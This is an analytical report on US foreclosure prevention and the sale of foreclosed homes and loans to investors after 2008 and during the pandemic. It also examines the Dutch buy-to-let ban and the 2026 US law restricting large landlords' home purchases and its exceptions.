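Unemployment benefits can prevent defaults without changing the mortgage. Hsu, Matsa and Melzer (2018), in *Unemployment Insurance as a Housing Market Stabilizer*, estimate that federal benefit extensions prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures between 2008 and 2013. According to the American Economic Association's *Home security* (2018), a summary of the study, this was two-thirds more than HAMP and a companion refinancing program prevented together.

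Some states pay laid-off workers much more than others. Using these differences, Hsu and colleagues found that an extra $3,600 in maximum unemployment benefits prevented 13 percent of the usual rise in missed mortgage payments after a layoff. The federal benefit extensions, which also varied by state, had a similar effect on foreclosures. Benefits helped even people who owed far more than their homes were worth, which is more evidence that few of them wanted to walk away from their mortgages.

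The estimate that federal extensions of unemployment benefits prevented 1.3 million foreclosures may be too high. Kessler (2019), in *Does Unemployment Insurance Stabilize the Housing Market?*, points out that most states tie their maximum benefit to average wages, so benefits are higher where the economy is stronger. Laid-off workers in those states may keep up their mortgages for other reasons, such as finding work sooner. When Kessler accounted for these differences between states, the estimated effect on missed payments fell by nearly 65 percent for regular state benefits and by 42 percent for the federal extensions, and neither effect could be distinguished from zero. If the number of foreclosures prevented fell by the same 42 percent, it would be about 750,000, with a wide margin of error.

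The pandemic provided a better test of unemployment benefits, though for car loans and credit cards rather than mortgages. In the summer of 2021, 26 states cut off extra federal benefits early, arguably for political reasons and not because their economies had recovered. Flamang and Kancherla (2022), in *Unemployment Insurance as a Financial Stabilizer*, found that missed payments then became much more sensitive to local unemployment. They calculate that the expanded benefits had prevented about 59 percent of the months in which borrowers would have been behind. But these benefits were unusually generous, exceeding the lost wages of many low-paid workers.

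Arslan, Degerli and colleagues argue that households save less and take on larger mortgages when they can always count on generous benefits, which leaves them and their banks more exposed in a recession. This argument applies less to an unexpected emergency increase in benefits.

### The pandemic

Unemployment reached almost 15 percent in the spring of 2020, well above its peak after 2008, but no wave of foreclosures followed. The pandemic is the closest thing to a test of how to handle a large income shock, although the government used several measures at once and house prices were rising.

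In March 2020 Congress gave anyone with a federally backed mortgage the right to forbearance for up to a year, later extended to 18 months. These loans made up 65 to 70 percent of the market, and many other lenders offered similar terms. Borrowers only had to state that the pandemic had caused them financial hardship, without sending any documents. HAMP's paperwork had excluded many people. By contrast, *Lessons Learned from Mortgage Borrower Policies and Outcomes during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Gerardi, Lambie-Hanson and Willen, 2022) reports that more than 80 percent of borrowers who missed payments between April and June 2020 got forbearance. A separate ban on foreclosures, which lasted until July 31, 2021, mainly helped people who were already behind before the pandemic.

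The offer of forbearance didn't lead to mass abuse. *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* (Cherry, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 90 percent of eligible mortgage borrowers never used it. Early on, about a third of those who enrolled kept making their payments and treated forbearance as insurance.

Cherry and colleagues would have expected the rise in unemployment to push mortgage defaults to a peak of 6.8 percent. The recorded rate averaged less than 2 percent, which implies 1.5 to 2.5 million "missing defaults". Part of this gap exists because lenders had to report loans in forbearance as current. Gerardi and colleagues count every missed payment and find that the share of loans past due approached the levels of the financial crisis.

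Of about 5 million mortgages that entered forbearance, roughly 1 million were still in it in October 2021. Cherry and colleagues estimated that borrowers in long forbearance would owe about $14,200 each by September 2021, or 3.4 months' income. Many could not have paid that in one sum, but most borrowers who had missed several payments didn't have to. The lender moved the missed amount into an interest-free second loan, due when the borrower sold the house or paid off the mortgage, and the old monthly payment resumed. Borrowers whose income had fallen permanently could also get a loan modification.

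Forbearance also protected credit scores. In February 2010, about a tenth of borrowers who were behind on their mortgages had scores of 622 or higher. In February 2021, a tenth had scores of 788 or higher. Owners who had to sell would therefore find it easier to buy again than the families who lost homes after 2008.

Forbearance was only part of the reason households coped. Gerardi and colleagues calculate that lost income alone would have raised mortgage payments as a share of Americans' disposable income by about 0.2 percentage points. At first, forbearance was enough to offset this. In all but one quarter, income support had a larger effect than forbearance and lower interest rates combined. It also cost far more than forbearance. The $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits cost over $263 billion, while borrowers of all kinds had postponed $86 billion of payments by May 2021 and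 would repay most of it.

Help reached most of the people who fell behind, but lower interest rates mainly helped people who hadn't. To refinance, borrowers had to leave forbearance, make three payments in a row, and pay fees. Rates of missed payments and refinancing differed sharply by race among borrowers with common types of mortgage.

| Borrowers | At least 60 days behind before the pandemic | At least 60 days behind in mid-2020 | Refinanced by March 2021 |
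|---|---|---|---|
| Black | About 3% | 13% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | About 1% | 11% | 15% |
| Asian | About 1% | 8% | 22% |
| White | About 1% | 6% | Almost 19% |

Among borrowers who were behind on payments in August 2020, between 83 and 88 percent of each group had forbearance. Borrowers with above-median incomes received 55 percent of the postponed payments on all types of debt, mainly because they had larger loans. Forbearance also depended on the servicer. Cherry and colleagues found less of it at nonbank lenders, even among similar borrowers with the same legal right to it.

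Gerardi and colleagues warn that forbearance may work less well next time, because many people went back to work within months and most owners had gained enough equity from years of rising prices to sell if they had to. Cherry and colleagues suspect that forbearance helped keep prices from falling by keeping distressed homes off the market. That is plausible, but lower mortgage rates were also pushing prices up.

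### Ending the relief on FHA loans

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures mortgages for people who often have small down payments and little savings. Its pandemic relief continued long after the emergency. In January 2025 the FHA planned to replace that relief in February 2026 and to limit borrowers to one permanent form of help, such as a modification, every 18 months. In April 2025 it decided to end the relief earlier, on September 30, 2025, and lengthened the wait to 24 months, according to Financial Services Perspectives, a legal blog. A borrower who got a modification in January 2025 and lost a job that November could not get another until January 2027.

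FHA (2025) argued that the old rules had "set up many FHA borrowers for failure" and put its insurance fund at risk. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD further revises servicing and claims requirements and loss mitigation options* (2025) quotes the government's concern that more borrowers were defaulting again after getting help. Borrowers must now also confirm they can afford the new payment. This is reasonable if repeated relief only adds to a debt the family can't repay, but if a borrower defaults again after a second job loss, that doesn't prove the first modification was a mistake.

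*Foreclosure Tides are Rising, But Far from a Wave* (McKeveny, 2026) reports that 1.6 percent of FHA loans were in foreclosure by the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.9 percent a year earlier. More than half of the increase came in that quarter, soon after the relief ended. The timing suggests that ending the relief contributed, but the relief had probably only postponed some of these foreclosures.

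### When the wage does not come back

Suppose the family with the $214,000 mortgage could barely cover its bills before one earner lost a job that brought home $1,500 a month. Forbearance works well if that earner finds work at the old wage after six months. The family skips $8,520 in mortgage payments, draws $480 from savings to cover the rest of the $9,000 in lost wages, and can then cover its monthly bills again.

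If the job loss is permanent, forbearance only gives the family time to look for another job. After a year without mortgage payments, unpaid interest has added about $14,000 to the family's debt. To sell the house, they would now need about $59,000 in cash instead of $45,250, unless prices have risen. A modification can help only if the new wage is high enough. The table gives the family's monthly surplus or shortfall.

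| New take-home wage | Old payment of $1,420 | 40 years at 6.5% ($1,253) | 40 years at 4% ($894) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $0 | +$167 | +$526 |
| $1,100 | −$400 | −$233 | +$126 |
| $600 | −$900 | −$733 | −$374 |
| None | −$1,500 | −$1,333 | −$974 |

If the new job pays $1,100 a month, the family can keep the house as long as the lender both extends the loan and cuts the interest rate. If it pays $600, the family can't keep the house unless it cuts other spending or the lender makes much larger concessions. With no new wage, the family would be $80 a month short even if it paid nothing on the mortgage, so lending to it for longer would only increase its debt.

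Forgiving debt becomes more useful at this point. If the lender wrote off $45,250, the family could sell the house and owe nothing. It would no longer be an owner, but it could avoid foreclosure and choose when to sell. *The Solvency Paradox* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating households whose incomes fall for short or long periods. In the model, forbearance works well for temporary income losses, while lasting ones require reducing the debt.

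Ji and colleagues also tested shared-responsibility mortgages, which adjust automatically in bad times, and found that their benefit fell between the two. In one version, the payment follows an index of local house prices. A 25 percent fall in the index would cut the family's payment from $1,420 to $1,065, almost enough to make up for a new job that pays $400 less. The family would not have to apply for the relief, and a slow servicer could not delay it. But the payment would not change if the family lost a wage while local house prices held steady. Tying the payment to average local income would help when a whole town lost work, though not when only a few people did. Tying it to the borrower's own income would help in both cases, but the lender would have to check that income regularly and would probably charge a higher interest rate from the start.

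## How public agencies shaped who bought foreclosed homes

After 2008, a public body often decided how to sell a house, and to whom, when relief had failed and no one outbid the lender at the foreclosure auction. The government had controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since September 2008. The FHA, part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insured many other troubled loans. Together the three held about half of the country's bank-owned homes by late 2011, according to the Federal Reserve's *The U.S. Housing Market* (2012). Their rules could make buying easier either for companies with cash or for families that needed a mortgage.

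### The case for turning foreclosed homes into rentals

In January 2012, the Federal Reserve sent Congress a paper on the housing market. About 2 million vacant homes had been for sale in mid-2011, perhaps a quarter of them bank-owned, and lenders might take possession of another million a year in 2012 and 2013. House prices were falling while rents were rising, so Federal Reserve staff suggested renting out some of the homes. They estimated that about two-fifths of Fannie Mae's homes would earn more than 8 percent of their sale price in rent each year, after expenses.

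The staff were cautious about selling to large investors. Bulk buyers had usually paid much less than families, partly because no lender offered a mortgage on a portfolio of houses. A seller would also have to keep homes off the market while assembling enough of them in one area. The paper therefore discussed alternatives, such as letting Fannie Mae rent out the homes itself or giving tenants an option to buy. It also suggested holding back part of an investor's pay until the investor had proved to be a good landlord.

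The National Association of Realtors, whose members earn commissions on individual sales, opposed bulk sales within two weeks (NAR, *FED White Paper*, 2012). In April the Federal Reserve confirmed that banks could rent out their foreclosed homes while looking for a buyer (Calculated Risk, *Federal Reserve Issues Statement on Rental of REOs*, 2012).

### What the pilot sold

In February 2012 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates and controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced a pilot sale of Fannie Mae homes to investors. The buyers had to rent the homes out and could not sell any for three years. Fannie Mae offered 2,490 properties in eight regional pools. The agency's inspector general reviewed the sale in *Additional FHFA Oversight Can Improve the Real Estate Owned Pilot Program* (2013). Of 73 applicants, 42 qualified to bid, six made final offers and three won.

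| Area | Buyer | Homes | Estimated value | Value implied by the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Pacifica | 699 | $81.5 million | $78.1 million |
| Chicago | Cogsville | 94 | $13.7 million | $11.8 million |
| Las Vegas, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Riverside | Colony Capital | 970 | $156.8 million | $176.0 million |
| Total | | 1,763 | $252.0 million | $265.9 million |

On these figures, buyers got no fire-sale discount overall, because the deals valued the homes at about 5 percent more than their estimated value, although the Chicago homes sold for 14 percent less than theirs. Fannie Mae and FHFA kept the eighth pool, 541 properties in Atlanta, because no bid beat what Fannie Mae expected to get by selling them individually.

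The three investors paid only $48.5 million up front, because each bought a share in a partnership much like those of the Resolution Trust Corporation. At first, Fannie Mae would receive 90 percent of the cash and the investor 10 percent. The investor's share would rise to 50 percent after a threshold of four times what it had paid, then fall to 30 percent if its returns were high enough. Fannie Mae expected to collect $308 million over eight years from about 2,300 homes, compared with $293 million from ordinary sales. The expected gain of $15 million, or about 5 percent, depended on future rents and house prices, and Fannie Mae would bear most of any loss.

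The inspector general found that a contractor had scored 12 of 47 applications incorrectly. Six applicants who should have failed advanced, though none won a pool. FHFA replied that it had kept the criteria flexible to attract different kinds of partnerships.

FHFA (2012) said it was encouraged by the pilot's results, but Inside Mortgage Finance's *Experts Critical of GSE REO-to-Rental Pilot* (2012) had already reported doubts that the program would go any further. No second sale had taken place by September 2013.

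The pilot was tiny compared with everything else that Fannie Mae and the investors were doing:

| Group of homes | Number |
|---|---|
| Sold through the pilot | 1,763 |
| Fannie Mae's total sales in a year | About 200,000 |
| Bought by Blackstone by October 2013 | Just under 40,000 |
| Held by all institutional owners by 2015 | 170,000–300,000 |

The pilot homes would have made up about 1 percent or less of institutional holdings in 2015, even if the investors had kept them all. At its early July 2013 pace, American Homes 4 Rent, which did not take part, would have bought as many houses as the whole pilot in about a month. Colony's 970 pilot homes equaled about 3 percent of what its merged rental company owned in 2016.

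### Selling the loan instead of the house

Public agencies sold many more unpaid mortgages than they sold houses in bulk. In a distressed loan sale, the investor buys the right to collect the debt and then decides whether to modify the loan, accept a short sale or foreclose. HUD sold about 111,000 loans through its main program, which ran from 2010 to 2016. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sold another 173,571 between August 2014 and the end of 2024, according to FHFA's *Enterprise Non-Performing Loan Sales Report* (2024).

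Winning bids in HUD's mortgage sales rose from about 40 percent of the unpaid debt in 2012–2013 to about 60 percent in 2014–2015, according to HUD's *Report to the Commissioner on Post-Sale Reporting* (2015). At 60 percent, an investor would pay $128,400 for the $214,000 mortgage on the $187,500 house from the earlier examples.

The investor could cut the family's debt to $170,000 and charge 5 percent interest over 30 years. The family would then pay $913 a month instead of $1,420 and would have equity again. If the family kept paying, the investor would earn about 7.7 percent a year. The investor could instead foreclose. If foreclosing cost $15,000, the house would cost the investor $143,400 in total, and net rent of $10,500 a year would return 7.3 percent, plus any rise in the house's price.

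Modifying a mortgage and foreclosing on it bring such similar returns that the investor's business may determine whether the family keeps its home. A company experienced in collecting mortgage payments can modify loans cheaply, while a rental company may want the house to rent out.

HUD defended its loan sales on the grounds that the borrowers had run out of options. The average loan sold was nearly two and a half years behind, and a buyer could forgive debt, which the FHA could not. By August 2015, 45.5 percent of the loans had no outcome yet. Of the rest, 49.4 percent had avoided foreclosure, a category that included short sales, in which the family still loses the house. Borrowers were paying again on only 20.5 percent of the loans with a known outcome.

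HUD assumed that lenders would have foreclosed on all of these homes without the sales. GAO's *Federal Housing Administration* (2019) tested this by comparing sold loans with unsold ones matched on traits such as location, length of delinquency and debt relative to the home's value. After two years, 43 percent of the sold loans had ended in foreclosure, compared with about 36 percent of the unsold ones. If the sales caused that whole gap, they added almost 8,000 foreclosures. But the matching could not account for every difference between the borrowers, so the true effect may be smaller.

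Loan outcomes depended heavily on the buyer. Among the large buyers that GAO examined, the foreclosure rate after two years ranged from 31 to about 90 percent. Some buyers modified no loans, and one modified 46 percent.

Results for sold loans improved after HUD tightened its rules. From 2015, buyers had to wait 12 months rather than six before foreclosing on people who lived in the home, and had to offer eligible borrowers a modification designed to lower the payment. Loans sold in 2016 did at least as well as similar unsold loans. The new rules probably helped, but one buyer with a good record also bought 82 percent of the loans in the first 2016 sale and 56 percent in the second.

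The Urban Institute's *FHA's Distressed Asset Stabilization Program Should Be Improved, Not Abandoned* argues that HUD should have kept the program because of changes such as those made in mid-2016, when HUD required buyers to offer qualified borrowers debt forgiveness first and barred buyers from abandoning difficult properties. HUD held only one more sale under those rules.

The sales may also have cost the public money. HUD set its minimum prices as if every loan would end in foreclosure, although about a third of similar unsold loans had better outcomes. GAO estimates that the winning bids for 31 percent of the pools met HUD's minimum but would have fallen short of a more realistic one.

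FHFA reports better results for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The loans they sold avoided foreclosure more often than a benchmark of similar unsold loans. This comparison is weaker than GAO's because the benchmark loans were already delinquent at the start of 2014, while the sold loans came later, when higher house prices gave more borrowers a way to avoid foreclosure. Foreclosure was also much more common for vacant homes (75.8 percent) than for homes where the borrower still lived (28.9 percent).

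Federal agencies sold more than 745,000 loans, about 99 percent of them to Wall Street buyers, according to *Fire Sales to Wall Street*, a report by Salcedo and Sen (2025) for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund. Some of these buyers have close ties to landlords. Pretium, the largest buyer of unpaid loans from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, owns and manages 94,000 houses, and American Homes 4 Rent founded another buyer.

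But the number of loans is a poor measure of how many houses became rentals. Borrowers had resumed paying on more than 443,000 of the 745,000 loans. In HUD's 2015 figures, buyers were holding only 4.8 percent of the homes as rentals, or roughly 2,200 homes if that is a share of the loans with a known outcome. Other foreclosed homes may have later been sold to landlords, but these figures would not include them.

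### Guaranteed debt, taxes and low interest rates

In January 2017, Fannie Mae helped a large landlord more directly by guaranteeing a $1 billion, ten-year loan to Invitation Homes, secured on about 7,200 houses. If Invitation Homes failed to pay, Fannie Mae would cover the investors who had funded the loan, so they could accept a lower interest rate. A rate half a percentage point lower, for example, would save the company $5 million a year, or nearly $700 a house.

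Invitation Homes was already one of the largest landlords of its kind, so the guarantee made an existing business cheaper to finance. Freddie Mac also tried lending to landlords with many houses. In August 2018 FHFA ended both experiments after concluding that large landlords could borrow without this help. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac continued to buy ordinary mortgages taken out by small landlords.

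Tax rules help landlords too, but they did not change in a way that would explain the buying after 2011. REITs had been avoiding corporate tax for decades. Landlords can also deduct interest, repairs and an allowance for the building's wear. Owners who live in their homes get tax advantages as well, since they pay no tax on the rent they save, and a married couple can usually keep up to $500,000 of gain tax-free when they sell.

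Low interest rates are a better explanation for the timing, although the Federal Reserve cut them to revive the whole economy. In the earlier example of two bids for one house, cheaper capital was enough for the fund to outbid the family. A lower mortgage rate would reduce the family's monthly payment, but its savings would still limit its bid because the lender requires a down payment. Low rates can therefore favor the fund even when both borrow at lower rates.

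### Giving residents the first chance

Fannie Mae introduced its First Look program in 2009. For the first 15 days after it listed a foreclosed home, only people who planned to live there, public bodies and some non-profits could buy it. Buyers who said they would move in had to promise to stay for at least a year, so the rule worked only if someone checked that they did.

A first-look period gives a family time to arrange a mortgage and an inspection, but it doesn't lower the price or make a bank more willing to lend. It also starts too late to affect the foreclosure auction, where the early institutional owners bought many of their houses.

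About two-thirds of Fannie Mae's foreclosed homes went to people who would live in them, according to FHFA OIG. At 200,000 sales a year, that is more than 130,000 homes annually. Some of these buyers would have bought their homes even without the head start the rule gave them, so the total doesn't measure the rule's effect.

FHFA later extended the idea to homes that investors took after buying a delinquent Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac loan. From May 2021, investors could sell such a home only to a buyer who would live there or a non-profit during its first 20 days on the market, a period FHFA lengthened to 30 days in June 2023. But an investor that keeps the house as a rental never has to list it, so landlords can still acquire houses through loan sales.

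Congress also gave local governments and non-profits about $7 billion through the Neighborhood Stabilization Program, in three rounds between 2008 and 2010. They could use it to buy foreclosed or abandoned homes, repair them, and sell or rent them to households earning up to 120 percent of the local median income, or to demolish buildings that weren't worth saving. At $100,000 a home, including repairs, the full amount would have covered 70,000 homes, less than 1 percent of the foreclosures from 2007 through 2016, though recipients could use money from resales to pay for more.

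The program's rules made it hard for its buyers to compete for good houses. They had to pay less than the appraised value and complete reviews before closing, while an investor could offer more in cash and close within days. In 2010 the agencies responded by letting local programs see many foreclosed homes before the public could bid.

Non-profits also had to compete with large firms in HUD's loan sales. In 2012, HUD created neighborhood pools whose buyers had to achieve an approved result for at least half the loans, such as getting the borrower to pay again or selling the house to someone who would live there. Large firms could bid on these pools, and Bayview, an asset manager, had taken 39 percent of the loans in them by mid-2015. That July, HUD offered its first pool reserved for non-profits and local governments, and three groups bid.

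Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac offered smaller pools of loans with about two extra weeks to bid. Non-profits won 36 percent of the nearly 3,500 loans in these pools but have won no pool since 2021, according to Salcedo and Sen. One of Fannie Mae's small pools in December 2024 had just 22 loans, but the borrowers owed $5.5 million on homes worth about three times that. Few local housing groups can raise that much cash for a single purchase, even with extra time to bid.

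Non-profits and governments bought a larger share of the loans in a later HUD program, which sells loans on vacant homes whose owners have died. They bought about a quarter of its nearly 17,000 loans, and for-profit investors bought the rest, just under 75 percent. HUD had planned to give non-profits and governments priority, and HUD (2025) describes pools set aside for them. But Salcedo and Sen cite a 2024 audit which found that HUD had not vetted the non-profits well enough to be sure they were financially sound.

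California went further by changing the foreclosure auction. Senate Bill 1079, which took effect in 2021, bars sellers from bundling houses at auction. If an investor makes the winning bid on a building with one to four homes, certain other buyers have 15 days to say they intend to bid and up to 45 days to produce the money. A tenant living there can buy the property by matching the winning bid, while people who plan to move in, non-profits and public bodies must exceed it.

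If a company wins a rented house at a foreclosure auction for $400,000, the tenant can buy it for the same price but has only 45 days to find the money, which usually means getting a loan faster than normal. The right is therefore of little use to most tenants without the backing of a lender or non-profit. The right to outbid the winner also attracted investors who used other people or friendly non-profits as fronts, and in 2022 the legislature tightened the eligibility rules. The ban on selling houses in bundles may matter less than it appears to, since the large landlords individually chose most of the houses they bought at auction.

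### Whether policy created the industry

The American Economic Liberties Project's *How Build-To-Rent Homes Limit Single-Family Home Supply and Squeeze Affordability* (2026) claims that federal policy "jump-started this new asset class". The timing is consistent with this, since the Federal Reserve paper and the pilot appeared in early 2012, just before the large landlords grew fastest. An FHFA official also told Congress that the pilot was meant partly to gauge investors' interest in scattered rental houses.

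But the firms bought nearly all of their early houses elsewhere. The founders of Waypoint and American Homes 4 Rent had started before the pilot existed. HUD had sold only about 2,000 loans before September 2012, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began their loan sales after the firms' fastest growth had begun. The first bond backed by rental houses, issued in 2013, had no federal guarantee. The pilot may have reassured investors that the federal government approved of the business, but nobody has measured that effect.

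In their defense, the agencies argue that empty homes were decaying and few families could borrow. Empty homes were a serious problem in places such as Detroit and Cleveland, where appraisers valued more than half of the agencies' foreclosed homes at under $20,000, but large landlords mostly avoided those cities. In the pilot, tenants already occupied 85 percent of the homes on offer. Fannie Mae itself thought that selling to people who would live in the homes did more to stabilize a neighborhood, and those homes often sold in less than 60 days for close to the market price.

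Federal policy was partly responsible for shutting many families out of borrowing. In 2011 fewer than half of lenders would offer a mortgage to someone with a credit score of 620 and a 10 percent down payment, even though Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were willing to buy such loans. According to the Federal Reserve, one reason was that the two companies could force a lender to take back a loan that went bad if they found fault with the paperwork. This protected taxpayers from losses on old mortgages but made lenders wary of granting new ones. A looser policy might have brought more families into the bidding than a 15-day head start did, but it would have increased public losses if those families also stopped paying.

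## Laws that limit institutional buying

First Look gave families a head start on buying some foreclosed homes, but landlords could still buy them afterward. Dutch cities went further in 2022 and began barring buyers from renting out many of the homes they bought. Researchers have had several years to study that ban. A US law will bar the largest landlords from buying most houses from January 2027, but it has so many exceptions that its effect in a housing crisis would depend largely on how landlords, regulators and courts interpret them.

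### The Dutch ban

Dutch cities can require a permit to rent out homes bought below a certain price in neighborhoods they choose, with each city setting its own price cap. The requirement lasts for four years after the purchase, and cities rarely grant a permit except for renting to a relative. New homes and those that already had long-term tenants are exempt. Landlords can still legally buy the homes covered by the rule, but few would leave one empty for four years. The rule applies to landlords of every size, and most of those it affects are individuals with a few properties.

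Rotterdam introduced the ban on January 1, 2022, in 16 of its 71 neighborhoods, for homes with a tax value below €355,000. In *Buy-to-Live vs. Buy-to-Let*, Francke, Hans and colleagues (2023) compared the change in sales of these homes with the change in sales below the same cap in adjacent neighborhoods. Factors such as rising interest rates would affect both groups, so the researchers attributed the difference between the two changes to the ban.

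| Share of homes bought by | Regulated, before | Regulated, after | Adjacent, before | Adjacent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 34.9% | 9.2% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| First-time buyers | 42.6% | 62.4% | 43.9% | 47.4% |

Investors' share of purchases fell by 25.7 points in the regulated neighborhoods and rose by 0.3 points in the adjacent ones, a difference of 26 points. Part of this difference reflects a rush to buy in December 2021, just before the ban. Without that month, the estimated effect is 23 points, or about three-quarters of investors' earlier share. First-time buyers took over more than half of those purchases. Investors didn't noticeably shift their buying to the adjacent neighborhoods.

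House prices hardly changed. The 2023 estimate for Rotterdam is a rise of 0.1 percent, with a margin of error from -1.5 to 1.7 percent. Korevaar (2025), in *Real Estate Investors and Housing Policy*, reports later results showing a temporary rise of about 1 percent. Losing a third of the buyers would normally lower prices, but the Dutch market was booming and other buyers seem to have offered about as much. Investors may have been winning because they didn't need a mortgage, which made their offers safer for the seller. Some families may also have paid more for a street where they expected fewer short-term tenants. The comparison between neighborhoods would miss any effect on citywide prices.

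The Dutch result comes from a housing boom, so it is a poor guide to a wave of forced sales. Francke and colleagues suggest that investors may have a larger effect on prices when nobody else is willing to buy.

The effect on rents is unknown. The 2023 paper reported a rise of about 4 percent, or €50 a month, based on 2,677 rental listings. Korevaar, one of the researchers, says they dropped this result after they couldn't reproduce it with listings from another provider.

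The ban made it harder for poorer people to live in these homes. In Rotterdam, households renting from investors ranked 19 percentiles lower in the national income distribution than owner-occupants of comparable homes. The rented homes also housed about 0.3 more adults each, so for every 100 homes that went to owner-occupants instead, roughly 30 adults had to live elsewhere.

The benefits for buyers also faded. By 2026, 72 municipalities had adopted the ban. The official evaluation, *De relevantie van de opkoopbescherming toen en nu* (Wever, Frinking and colleagues, 2026), found an effect on investors and first-time buyers only where the ban began before the second quarter of 2023. Higher taxes on landlords, stricter rent rules and rising interest rates also discouraged investors, including in places without a ban. According to the evaluation, the ban and these measures could together shrink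 the supply of rentals. In July 2026 the Dutch housing minister confirmed in *Brief van de minister van Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening* that the governing parties had agreed to change the ban.

### How the American law came about

In January 2026 President Trump signed an executive order declaring that large investors should not buy houses that families could otherwise buy. It directed federal agencies, as well as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to limit such purchases. The order's argument, as quoted by the Greenfield Recorder, was that "hardworking young families cannot effectively compete for starter homes with Wall Street firms."

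The housing bill that the House passed in February had no provisions on institutional investors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*. In March the Senate added a purchase ban that allowed build-to-rent but required landlords to sell the houses within seven years. The Real Estate Roundtable, an industry group, called this an unconstitutional "forced sale". The House removed the requirement in May, and the final bill left it out. The final votes were 85–5 in the Senate and 358–32 in the House, according to Goodwin's *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*. Trump refused to sign the bill until Congress passed another one on voter identification, so it became law without his signature on July 11, 2026.

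Under the enacted text, *Homes are for people, not corporations* in the U.S. Code, the ban and its penalties start 180 days after July 11, on January 7, 2027. Until then, a landlord of any size can still buy any house. The ban and penalties end 15 years after they start, on January 7, 2042. Some press reports suggest that the ban already applies. The Real Deal's *Wall Street landlords find wiggle room in new US housing law* (2026), for example, describes the act as having taken effect in July.

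### Who counts as one investor

The ban applies to for-profit companies and funds with "investment control" of at least 350 houses. A duplex counts as a house, but a manufactured home does not. A company can control a house without owning it, for example by managing the fund that owns it, or by holding more than 25 percent of a class of the owner's shares, unless it is a passive investor. A firm that manages three funds with 150 houses each controls 450 houses and is over the limit. Landlords therefore can't avoid the ban just by dividing their houses among subsidiaries.

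Houses bought after July 11, 2026 under one of the exceptions don't count toward the act's 350-house threshold. By this wording, a landlord with 300 houses could buy another 1,000 run-down ones under the renovation exception and stay below the threshold.

If a landlord breaks the ban, the government can sue it for up to $1 million per violation or three times the price of the house, whichever is greater. For a $144,000 house, the maximum is $1 million, about seven times the price.

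Landlords above the threshold must also report to HUD each year how many houses they control and in which cities, except for cities where they own ten or fewer. The first reports are due by January 7, 2027, and could settle much of the disagreement over how many houses the largest landlords have. The reporting duty has no end date, but the act's fines cover only illegal purchases, not failures to report.

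### One foreclosed house and its routes to a large landlord

Suppose it is 2028, and the family with the $214,000 mortgage has lost its home after a wave of layoffs. The house would normally sell for $187,500, but few local families can get a mortgage and the best bids are around $144,000. A landlord with 80,000 houses wants to buy it and rent it out. The landlord can't outbid everyone at the auction, as it could have in 2012, but the act leaves it several other ways to buy the house.

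The act allows purchases under a program for tenants to "boost homeownership". The landlord must offer to report the tenant's rent payments to credit bureaus. The program must also include a 30-day "first look" and a right of first refusal, which normally lets a tenant match another buyer's offer if the owner decides to sell. The act doesn't require financial help toward a purchase or set a deadline for putting the house up for sale. The landlord could buy the house for $144,000, rent it to a family that had just lost its own, and keep it for decades. As worded, this may be the act's widest exception, though a court might reject a program in which no tenant ever buys.

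The renovation exception lets the landlord buy a house that fails structural or other basic parts of the local building code, as long as it substantially repairs the house and spends at least 15 percent of the purchase price on improvements. On a $144,000 house, that is $21,600. American Homes 4 Rent's typical $10,000 renovation in 2013 would have fallen well short, and new paint and flooring don't fix a code violation. But a house that has been empty for a year may fail the code because of burst pipes or a leaking roof. The spending requirement also falls with the price, to $9,000 on a $60,000 house, so a fire sale makes this exception easier to use.

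Until January 7, 2029, large landlords can buy from investors that the act doesn't cover. A smaller investor with 20 houses could win the auction at $144,000 and resell to the large landlord for $155,000. The act doesn't set a minimum time for the first buyer to own the house, but if the two agreed on the resale beforehand, the government might argue that they had acted together. The act also doesn't define "investor" for this purpose. If a bank with a foreclosed house counts as one, large landlords could buy bank-owned homes directly until the same date.

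An investor can acquire a house by buying its unpaid mortgage and then foreclosing, which cost $143,400 in the earlier loan-sale example. The act counts a foreclosure as a purchase but exempts lenders, servicers and others with a legal right to the house. To qualify, they must be acting to limit a loss or meet their obligations on the loan, and "not as a long-term investment strategy". That condition should rule out buying loans to acquire rental houses.

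A separate exception covers houses taken to settle "debts previously contracted in good faith", and it has no such condition on long-term investment. It is unclear whether this exception protects a fund that bought the loan after the family had stopped paying. The act also sets no deadline for selling a house taken under either exception, unlike North Dakota's farmland law, which gave lenders ten years.

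Under the act, large landlords can buy houses from one another if the seller owned them on July 11, 2026 or acquired them lawfully afterward. A large loan investor that took a house through a lawful foreclosure could apparently sell it to a landlord that planned to keep it. Large landlords can also still merge, although earlier mergers raised rents slightly in areas where both companies owned houses.

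The build-to-rent exception covers new houses, so it doesn't help the landlord buy the family's home. It would also lead to little building in a slump, because foreclosed houses would be much cheaper than new ones. But a builder with 200 unsold houses and a loan to repay could sell them all to a large landlord at a discount. Families might have bought some of those houses a few years later.

If the ban threatens to harm the housing market, including by making it hard for owners to sell in an orderly way, the Treasury can issue regulations to limit the disruption. But it can't change the 350-home threshold or the act's other definitions, so it is unclear how much it could relax the ban in a crisis. Writing regulations also takes time, and Goodwin expects the ban to start before the Treasury has finished its first set.

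### What landlords have done so far

Dutch investors rushed to buy before their ban, but large American landlords have mostly been selling. They had 9,447 houses on the market in July 2026, up from 4,166 on February 1, according to Parcl Labs data cited in *Investor exodus begins as landmark rental home ban kicks in* (Once, 2026). About 54 percent of these listings had price cuts, compared with 38.7 percent of all homes for sale. Since January, the seven largest landlords had sold 3,180 more houses than they bought.

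The law probably contributed, but it doesn't force anyone to sell. Large landlords' holdings had already fallen in 2024 in all six areas that GAO studied. One company, VineBrook, accounted for about a fifth of the listings. It was asking an average of $150,000 a house, which some families could afford if they could get a mortgage. A listed house may go to another landlord or fail to sell, and the figures don't show who bought the houses that sold.

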